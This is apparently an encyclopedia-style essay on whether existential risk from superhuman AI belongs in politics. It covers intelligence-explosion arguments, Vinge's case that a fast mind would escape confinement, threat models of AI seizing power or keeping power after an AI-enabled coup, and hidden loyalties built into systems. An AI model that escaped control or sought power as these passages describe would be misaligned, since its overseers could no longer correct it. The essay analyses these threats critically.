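# Whether existential danger from transhuman AI is a matter for politics, and how politics should respond

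## What transhuman AI means and how it could end human self-government

"Transhuman AI" is a name from the 1990s for artificial intelligence that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Later writers mostly call it superintelligence or superhuman AI. In the 1990s a few computer scientists and futurists argued that people might build it within a generation and might then lose control of their own affairs. They disagreed about whether governments should step in, and some of them thought governments would fail even if they tried. People still disagree about both questions.

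The political sphere consists of the matters a society settles through collective decisions that bind everyone, using legislatures, courts, treaties and elections. Many important matters fall outside it. Most countries regulate the sale of medicines but let mathematicians choose their own problems, and for decades governments treated AI research much like mathematics. Asking whether superhuman AI is a political matter means asking whether voters and legislatures should decide about it or leave the decision to the people who build it.

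Transhuman AI could end human self-government, which is people's ability to make and reverse, through their institutions, the decisions that shape their lives. The ability to reverse decisions matters most. For example, a country that lets a central bank set interest rates still governs itself, because its parliament can take that power back.

### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by their probability, how many people they threaten, and how badly. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with an outcome it could never recover from, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

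The definition covers both extinction and survival in a permanently reduced state. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an "endurable" risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. Losing self-government would therefore be an existential catastrophe if people could never get it back and lost most of what they could have become, but a temporary loss would not by itself be one.

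Bostrom also explained why ordinary ways of handling risk do not work for existential risks. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that ends the species. Reducing existential risk is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, so markets will probably supply too little of it. Bostrom concluded that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

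The public-good argument gives us good reason to think that private companies will spend too little on precaution. It gives us less reason to think that governments will do better, because a single state also bears the whole cost of its precautions and gets only part of the benefit.

In Bostrom's account, risk also depends on what people know when they decide, which matters for politics. The first atomic test counted as an existential risk because some people worried beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this was physically impossible. By that standard, a government can face an existential risk from superhuman AI without proof that the disaster is possible. It does need some reason to take the possibility seriously, and the oldest such reason is an argument from the 1960s.

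### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, had already raised the possibility. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes a passage from 1951 in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and, at some stage, to take control. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the mechanism that most later writers adopted. The argument of Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that dates from 1965, runs like this:

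1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first one, so it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same in turn.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need to make.

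Good attached a condition to the last step, which was that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, which said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good later came to suspect that "survival" should read "extinction", as he wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers.

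Good left step 4 largely implicit. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made it explicit and rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic could see exactly which premise to deny. He distinguished AI of at least human level, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that the first kind will arrive, the second will follow soon after the first, and the third will follow soon after the second.

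Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which would include a law against the research. The argument therefore describes what happens if nobody stops superhuman AI, and does not show that it is inevitable. Chalmers thought that nothing internal to the study of AI could rule out somebody stopping it.

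Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which would make machines faster but not more intelligent. Other writers often conflate the two. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. In practice, physical limits would stop the acceleration, though perhaps only far beyond human speed.

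The weak point in Good's argument is that it doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the one that built it. The argument is therefore compatible both with growth that continues without limit and with growth that levels off. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, fifty generations would multiply the starting level by about 117. But if the first gain were 10% and each later gain were only four-fifths of the one before, intelligence would never exceed about 1.6 times the starting level, even though the improvements would never stop.

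Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the second pattern is more likely because good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry kept doubling the capacity of its hardware every two years, but only by enormously increasing labour and capital as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In Thorstad's view, machine researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries get made first whoever is looking.

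He also argued that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of the process can run arbitrarily fast and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

These are serious objections to an intelligence explosion, and advocates do tend to assume very fast growth. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. But Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and even slow growth can produce large gains over time. By his own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. That is too slow for an explosion in the usual sense, but it is only about five American presidential terms, and political institutions might still struggle to adapt in that time.

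### Vinge's singularity

Good wrote mainly about the design of machines. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, asked what would happen to everyone else. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, began as a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in Ohio in March 1993. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and people's existing models of the future stop working. Vinge described four routes to it:

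- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the pair counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the second and third routes intelligence amplification, as opposed to AI proper, and the term now usually includes the fourth as well. He thought amplification was probably easier, since it builds on minds that people already have. This is a problem for politics, because a legislature can identify an AI project much more easily than it can decide when a better network or interface has become dangerous. Vinge also did not think amplification was obviously safer, and he worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

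Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He based the forecast on the steady growth of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that the computing power needed to match the human brain was uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

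Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind may have insights that are similarly out of reach for people.

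### Whether people could confine it

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine "transhuman devices", examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical even for the weak kind of superhumanity. He compared it to shutting a person in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the person's own time, he wrote, the person would surely come up with a way out.

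A million minutes is about 1.9 years, so each minute the keepers spend thinking gives the prisoner nearly two years.

| Time for the keepers | Time for a mind running a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 1 week of parliamentary debate | about 19,000 years |

If a parliament spent a week debating whether to switch the machine off, the machine could do more thinking to prepare in that week than a person could do in all the time since farming began.

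The strength of this argument depends on several assumptions. Vinge's factor of a million is an illustration, not a measurement. Good had used the same figure for the speed advantage of electronic pulses over the brain's, but a mind that needs many slow steps to form a thought could lose most of that advantage. At a factor of a hundred, a week of debate gives the prisoner about 1.9 years, which is still a long time but no longer an absurd one.

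The example also assumes that a prisoner is short only of time to think. Real prisoners are also short of information and tools, and the machine would get both at its keepers' pace. To learn how a guard reacts to a certain remark, it would have to make the remark and then wait for what it experiences as months, so it could test very few of the plans it had time to make. It is also unclear whether a human-like mind could use all that time. Vinge himself wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which is only a day or two for the keepers if the machine thinks a million times faster than they do.

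Keepers could also run the machine only while it works on a question and pause it in between, which would eliminate the long idle centuries. This seems the most practical way to deal with the idle time, but it leaves a harder problem. People would build such a machine to use its answers, and an engineer who builds something to its design without fully understanding it has let the machine act on the world, even if it is still confined. If the machine were strongly superhuman, nobody outside might be able to tell a safe design from a dangerous one, and pausing the machine would not help with that.

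So Vinge's example is weaker than it looks as a proof that confinement must fail. It better supports the claim that rules would probably come too late if a parliament started writing them after such a machine was running.

### Machines that take power

The most familiar way self-government could end is that AI systems escape confinement and take control of what people now control, against their builders' wishes. Bostrom described how a simple mistake might be enough. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of solving a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the programmers specified a goal that left out everything else they cared about, not because of malice.

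In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argued from four premises. First, it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Second, if it is possible, incentives and coordination failures will lead someone to build it. Third, making such AI share its designers' goals is a hard technical problem, so some of it will probably have other goals. Fourth, power over humanity is useful for a very wide range of goals, so AI with these other goals will try to get it. Dung concluded that humanity will be permanently disempowered, perhaps extinct, before the century ends.

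Dung's first premise requires only continued progress, not an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's objections weaken it less than one might expect. The last premise looks more doubtful. Power would be useful for almost any goal, but a system with a flawed goal won't necessarily try to take it. Its aims might be narrow or end when a task is done, or it might judge that the attempt would fail.

That last possibility suggests what is probably the best objection to Bostrom's story. He explicitly assumes that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage" gives it the power to carry out its plan. If no system ever gets far ahead of the others, or of the people watching it, then early bids for power would be clumsy and would fail in public. Governments could then use trial and error, which Bostrom thought they would have to do without. This objection depends on progress being gradual and on people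 acting on the early failures.

### Institutions that no longer need citizens

Self-government could end without anyone losing a fight. Vinge repeated Drexler's remark that, given all that nanotechnology could do, "perhaps governments would simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Vinge also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived, but he did not connect the two ideas. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a full argument on that connection.

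They think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, but mainly because these systems cannot run without human work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A state that depends on people for its revenue, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

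Kulveit and colleagues then take away the dependence one piece at a time:

- **Taxes.** If AI systems produce most of the wealth, governments draw their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to invest in citizens or to listen to them. Oil states already show the pattern. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their governments tend to be more independent of the population because they live on resource income.
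- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that abuses the families they come from risks a mutiny. Automated forces remove that check, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grows.
- **Law.** Officials and judges apply rules with some human discretion. If AI systems draft, interpret and enforce the law, it may become too complex for citizens to use without a machine's help.

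Elections could continue throughout. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer and safer than before but have little influence over anything important. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even while economic measures show a boom.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the burden. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend more than ever on a state that no longer depended on them.

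The sharpest criticism is probably *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, who describes it as very rough notes. He accepts that most people could lose influence this way but denies that everyone would. He argues that wages may vanish, but people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. Heads of state and company chiefs would keep their formal powers. If their AI systems are obedient and honest, these leaders will learn from them that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that AI that works as intended disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

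This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it does little to show that self-government would survive. A world in which a few hundred owners and officials decide for eight billion people has lost self-government in the sense that matters here, even if all of those few hundred are human.

Davidson's other doubt is stronger. The process is slow, so people could see it coming and respond. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, resistance and organised politics. It would be historically unusual for a society to become powerless without a serious fight. People act on what they believe is coming, as depositors do in a bank run, and Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause upheaval before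 the technology itself does.

The fights Jedlička has in mind were ones in which ordinary people could withhold something. Strikes worked because owners needed workers, and uprisings often succeeded when soldiers refused to shoot. His criticism holds if people mobilise while governments still need their labour and obedience. If they wait until the tax base and the police are automated, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that protest will achieve little. The sources give no strong evidence either way, and comfortable conditions in the early stages would make it easy to wait.

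Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and well-designed AI might govern better. That may be true, and delegation is compatible with self-government as long as people can revoke it. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the means of revoking it erode while nobody uses them.

### A few people who seize power

The remaining danger is that a small group of people, or one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. The AI they have in mind surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and cyberattack.

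In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson first describes ordinary coups. A coup succeeds when everyone can see that no one is opposing it. In a military coup, officers turn troops on the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader dismantles the checks on the office. Both kinds of coup need many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse.

AI could remove the need for cooperation from officials and soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, giving them the equivalent of a large staff of brilliant planners and hackers who never leak. Dictatorships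 have usually had to worry about disloyal guards and succession. A regime with automated guards has less to fear, so a coup, which Bostrom's definition would normally class as endurable, might become a permanent loss.

The most doubtful part of the plan seems to be its reliance on a wide lead in AI. If several companies and several branches of government have AI of similar quality, the plotters' advantage shrinks, and their opponents also have AI that can work without tiring. A state could also refuse to put AI in charge of weapons until it had settled whose orders the systems obey.

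A different objection came up in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*. The leader of a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have people monitor it, so an AI system with its own goals could keep that power for itself. This risk should worry anyone planning a coup, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else, because the attempt would then end in a takeover by machines instead of by a clique.

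The objection also shows that the dangers are hard to separate in practice. Automated police make citizens less necessary, make a coup easier, and leave fewer people to stop a misbehaving AI system. But a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Putting all advanced AI under one closely guarded authority might lower the chance that a system escapes, but it would give that authority the sole access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Anyone who proposes to bring superhuman AI under political control has to explain who would oversee the people in charge of it.

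### Four answers

Writers since the 1990s have given four main answers to the question of whether this danger is a matter for politics.

- The people who build the machines should get on with making them safe, and governments should stay out of the way.
- Elected governments should control the technology by law, as they control other dangerous industries.
- Humanity should decide together whether to build superhuman AI at all, and should be prepared to decide against it.
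- Politicians should keep the danger off their agenda, because it is too speculative to legislate about or because it distracts them from harms that AI already causes.

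## The view that the builders should be left to it

In the late 1990s some of the people who took the danger most seriously wanted governments to stay out of it. They accepted that superhuman AI might end human control, and several thought it could kill everyone. But they expected laws against dangerous technologies to make disaster more likely, because people less fit to do the work would carry it on.

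Much of this debate took place on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The name comes from "extropy", which *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) defines as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. Members discussed Vinge's singularity with him in an exchange that included Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Many members were libertarians, and some were anarcho-capitalists, who wanted to replace the state with markets and private contracts.

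The list's members did not all agree about politics. In August 1999 one member complained that the list was losing its anarcho-capitalist bias. In *Re: Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, Bradbury (1999) answered that he wanted to balance freedom against the risks of very open societies.

### The principle of nonsuppression

The next day the argument turned to bans. A member named Edwin Evans had suggested that governments could postpone a nanotechnology disaster by outlawing assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. He reasoned that a ban could be quite effective because building them would take a lot of money and organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old AI theorist who expected nanotechnology to destroy the world unless AI came first, replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999) that a ban would backfire.

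Yudkowsky (2000) set out the principle more fully in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in 2001. "Singularitarians" was his word for people who work to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that they should not use coercion to stop the development of technologies they consider dangerous, a principle he modelled on the libertarian rule against starting violence. Persuasion was always allowed, and anyone whose project was deliberately attacked could fight back. He gave four arguments for the principle.

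**Technologists who try to ban each other's work all lose.** Yudkowsky wrote that for every person who loves one technology and fears another, there is probably someone with the opposite view. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by trying to ban the other's technology, but both end up worse off than if neither had tried. The table below illustrates it with one camp that builds AI and fears nanotechnology, and another that does the reverse. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the AI camp's ranking first.

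| | Nanotechnology camp leaves AI alone | Nanotechnology camp campaigns against AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI camp leaves nanotechnology alone | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| AI camp campaigns against nanotechnology | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each camp gets a better result by campaigning, whatever the other camp does. So both campaign, and both get their second-worst outcome when they could have had their second-best. Yudkowsky wrote that if his opponents got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to campaign himself, for regulation of nanotechnology.

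His intended opponent was a member called den Otter, whose website carried a proposal to monitor research on conscious AI and curb it if necessary. Den Otter agreed that mutual sabotage would probably kill everyone, but thought that letting Yudkowsky build his AI would do the same. For someone who believes that, the top left of the table is no better than the bottom right, so there is no dilemma. The argument is also about rival technologists who need a truce, but a parliament belongs to neither camp and could restrict both technologies without starting a feud.

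**Bans move the work to rogue states and into secrecy.** If democracies gave up nanotechnology, Yudkowsky expected Iraq to get it instead of the United States. If they banned AI, the project would have to run in secret, without public supervision or anyone to correct its errors. He compared this to the Second World War, when refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have let Hitler win. Vinge had similarly argued in 1993 that even if every government were in deadly fear of superhuman machines, each advance in automation would bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

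In a reply the same day, den Otter (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, doubted that the US military would drop its research because of a civilian ban. He thought a public scare would more likely make projects tighten their security, which would buy time. He preferred to talk scientists out of dangerous work rather than rely on the law, since many who built the atomic bomb later regretted it.

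A ban's chance of success depends largely on how easy the work is to hide. Bradbury pointed out in the same thread that uranium mines and rocket launchers are large, expensive and fairly easy to observe, while nanotechnology and biotechnology need less space and money every year. He had heard of scientists in Moscow who assembled an atomic force microscope, an instrument for imaging and moving single atoms, during Russia's financial crisis.

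A year later, members of the list had the same argument about AI. Hal Finney, a programmer, expected AI to improve gradually and in commercial use, so that the public would debate its dangers long before it became superhuman. He thought society might then create "Turing Police" to restrict research. Brian Atkins was a director of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found that summer. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, replied that no government could watch every line of code that every hacker typed, especially once strong encryption was common. He also thought governments were very unlikely to outlaw this kind of software once it had become a huge market.

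Finney was broadly right about how AI would arrive. Atkins's point about the market has also held up, though his point about code has held up less well. The most capable AI systems turned out to need data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a hacker's computer. A government could police these data centres without reading anyone's code. But the computing needed for a given level of ability tends to fall, so governments may not keep this advantage.

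Yudkowsky's worry about secrecy also fits badly with his own plans. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to evade AI regulation if he couldn't defeat it, by moving the project to Australia or even China, or by going underground with anonymous programmers and encrypted code. He also hoped to finish before the subject became a public issue. At first he planned to publish the project's code and accounts, which would have allowed some outside checking, but in a note added after July 2000, he replaced this with a private research team. Since he planned for little public supervision, a ban would have removed less of it than his argument suggests.

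The point about rival states is stronger. A country that stops alone may well let a less careful one take the lead, and nothing den Otter wrote rules this out. But this risk is a reason for governments to act together, and it counts against acting at all only if they can't.

**Fear of one technology leads to regulation of the rest.** Yudkowsky thought that politicians frightened about nanotechnology would also notice AI, genetic engineering and everything else, so anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". Den Otter answered "So what?", since people can break or evade laws. Yudkowsky asked whether he really expected nanotechnology laws to be easier to evade than AI laws.

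Neither of them considered that a broad law might be good. If several technologies could end human self-government, a legislature would be right to notice all of them. The prediction also looks doubtful, because many countries banned human reproductive cloning around this time and the bans did not grow into general laws against advanced technology.

**No one knows enough to choose which technology to stop.** Yudkowsky compared suppressing a technology to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. For example, AI hardware might turn out to require nanotechnology research, in which case a ban on nanotechnology research would also stop AI. More generally, he thought people could not trust themselves to override others for the sake of a future they only imagined.

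This is a good reason for humility, but it applies to builders as well as to regulators. Choosing which technology to speed up takes the same knowledge as choosing which to stop, and Yudkowsky had already chosen AI. He might have answered that a ban forces one person's mistake on everyone, but so does a superhuman machine with the wrong goals, and a legislature can repeal a bad ban.

Of the four arguments, only the one about rivals still gives governments a substantial reason to hold back. The argument about mutual sabotage is sensible advice for a small movement, and the other two assume much of what they are meant to prove.

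### Stopping development and stopping spread

Den Otter's best example was nuclear weapons. He called suppressing their proliferation a great idea and said that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". He added that big governments, stupid as they may be, provide fairly good stability on average.

In reply, Yudkowsky narrowed his principle. He said that suppressing the creation of a technology only does more damage, but that he fully favoured suppressing its spread to others. He argued that if Zyvex, a small American nanotechnology company, succeeded, it should immediately conquer the world to stop anyone else from succeeding, and that the United States should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

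A libertarian needs a special reason to say this, and Yudkowsky gave one the next day. He argued that under ordinary conditions, everyone can keep the means of violence and unite against anyone who uses it first. With nanotechnology, the first person to use force might wipe out everyone else, leaving nobody to retaliate. He concluded that whoever got the technology first would have a duty to stop its spread by any means necessary.

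Den Otter thought this would have been a disaster in 1945. The United States had used up its few bombs on Japan and was not far ahead of the Soviet Union, whose huge and experienced armies could have held out until it had its own bombs. Even a successful conquest would probably have led to a nasty dictatorship that used nuclear weapons against local uprisings. Zyvex would need an AI to conquer the world, and the AI, rather than Zyvex, would then be the conqueror.

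Another member of the list, mark@unicorn.com (1999), who had complained about its politics, called both men "control freaks". He worked for a company that designed chips, and thought it absurd to expect death machines within days of a breakthrough, because software always lagged years behind hardware. Another post, *Re: Techo Ethics*, made the opposite complaint, that libertarians who give up every method of controlling megalomaniacs leave themselves defenceless against them.

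The distinction between development and spread is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which take a large industry to copy even when the design is known. It is much weaker for AI, because a finished AI system is a set of files that a single theft or leak can spread around the world. Den Otter seems to have been right when he argued that AI and nanotechnology would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, and that the best way to prevent their spread was therefore to hold them back for as long as possible.

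The nuclear example also undermines Yudkowsky's view that someone must conquer the world. Eighty years after the first test, only nine states have nuclear weapons, in large part because of treaties, inspections and pressure from governments. Nobody had to conquer the other states. The principle that a parliament must not stop a laboratory loses most of its appeal as a defence of liberty if it also allows the laboratory to rule the parliament.

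### What they would have done instead

None of these writers proposed to do nothing. Vinge thought people couldn't prevent the Singularity but could influence how it began, as a small push can decide the course of an avalanche. He hoped that intelligence amplification would give them more options. His proposals were practical:

- teams of people and computers that would work together on hard problems, on art and in chess tournaments
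- portable access to computers and networks
- decision software that people could guide as well as consult
- office networks designed to make a group more effective than its members
- links between nerves and computers, starting with artificial limbs
- experiments that connect the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures

Vinge estimated that a connection to the brain of even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus.

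Vinge worried about a "sinister elite" of amplified people because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and an amplified person would keep that instinct. A machine designed from scratch might be kinder than a creature descended from "fang and talon".

Amplification may also be only a temporary answer. Chess players formed teams with computers, as Vinge had suggested, and for some years the teams could beat computers playing alone. The programs then improved until a human partner added little. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, amplified people would stay in charge only until the machines could do as well without them.

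In the 1980s and 1990s, Drexler worked out a plan to contain dangerous nanotechnology devices. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book he co-wrote, describes a system in which researchers would build experimental devices only in sealed laboratories. Once a device passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply for everyone, but could not make anything else. People would then have little reason to break the safety rules, because they could already get what they wanted.

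This is a clever way to reduce the demand for a black market, but someone has to carry out the inspections. Drexler and his co-authors accepted that, and their Foresight Institute chapter treats better political control of technology as an important challenge. They answered "a clear yes" when asking whether people of goodwill can use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" when asking whether the world can keep the peace. Drexler therefore only partly agrees with those who would leave everything to the builders.

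Yudkowsky went furthest. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He guessed that, at the current pace, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, so he wanted AI by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005. He also wanted to avoid delay because about 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped that superhuman AI would end death.

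*The Plan to Singularity* approaches such decisions by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. In one of its examples, an action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while an alternative leads to chances of 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth +1, a war −1 and anything else 0, the action scores 0.20 and the alternative scores 0.25. The alternative is better because its much lower chance of war outweighs its slightly lower chance of a Singularity.

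By the same arithmetic, slowing AI down could be the right choice if it made AI safer. Yudkowsky rejected this because he believed nanotechnology would come first and would probably kill most people. Nanotechnology had not come by 2010, and sixteen years later nobody has built the weapons he feared. So his main reason for haste was wrong, and a law that delayed AI by ten years would not have had the result he predicted.

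His reasons for expecting a benevolent machine also changed. He had once felt sure that a superintelligent mind would be highly ethical and kind to people. In the 2001 revision of his *Principles*, he still thought it would probably be highly ethical, but described whether its ethics would include kindness to people as unknown. He now hoped to build "Friendly AI", which might respect the choices of every human being. Yet he wrote that if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal all of humanity could share.

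Most people would surely want a say in that, but Yudkowsky did not plan to give them one. He argued that the deepest questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and that voting on them would make matters worse. If a group of Singularitarians could vote on the AI's goals, he asked, why not the institute's board, the government or every television commentator? He preferred to leave the decision to whoever understood the machine best. To protect the engineers from interference, he proposed that they be free to leave and take the code with them.

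Letting the engineers decide is itself a rule about who decides, and it needs a justification just as a disputed rule about who can vote does. Engineers can use their expertise to find out whether a machine will pursue a certain goal, but not to determine whether everyone else should have to live with the result. Being free to leave with the code would protect engineers from their board without protecting the public from the engineers. Yudkowsky was still challenging advocates of regulation in 2003, but he later came to support a ban.

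### The charge of regulatory capture

Today's opponents of AI regulation often argue instead that it is regulatory capture. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law for companies that train the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*.

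Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to get the regulation it wanted. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

The charge has some economic logic. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion and 40% at one with $50 million. Large companies can therefore gain from a rule even though they have to obey it. They also have the staff to advise the officials who write the details.

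But the charge, though strong against a licence that every AI company would need, is weaker against Amodei's plan. His plan is for companies that already spend enormous sums on training, and its waiting period would slow the leaders most. A start-up that grew large enough would still have to comply, so the charge still partly applies.

Yudkowsky and Vinge took the danger as given and argued that government action would increase it. Sacks's capture argument concerns the motives of the people who ask for rules, and it would apply equally whether superhuman AI were deadly or harmless. A company can profit from a true warning, so even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, that is a reason to have someone else write the law, and a legislature would still have to decide whether it needs one.

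Builders and politicians have also swapped positions since 2000, when the builders were a few programmers who hoped politicians would not notice them. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company was asking for regulation, and an adviser to the president was arguing against it.

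## The view that elected governments should control it by law

A legislature that wanted to control superhuman AI would have to specify what the law forbids and how inspectors would catch people who break it. In the 1990s, warnings about such AI were more common than rules for controlling it. For example, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would probably overtake people within decades and then dominate them.

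In May 2003 Yudkowsky complained that he had heard many calls for regulation but none for a specific regulation. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had managed to do so yet. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered three days later on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity.

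### Why Hibbard did not trust the builders

The argument had begun on 9 May, when *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's plans for safe AI. The institute expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem.

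Hibbard replied that the researchers would not be in charge. They would publish their breakthroughs, sell them or make them for an employer. A government might also seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful systems would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that only wealthy organisations could own. Corporations would give their machines the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make these organisations protect everyone's interests, and that this would require a regulator with an agency to monitor AI development.

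He was right about the owners. A large AI data centre now costs more than five billion dollars, and a handful of companies train the most capable models. His remedy is less certain, because he counted governments among the organisations that people need protection from. He relied on voters to keep governments honest.

### The rule and two ways to enforce it

The rule in Hibbard's reply of 29 May is one sentence long. If a machine learns and is fast enough to carry out N or more operations per second, then "human happiness" must be the only thing that its training rewards at the start. He defined the terms as follows:

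- **Learning** means that the system's responses to inputs change over time.
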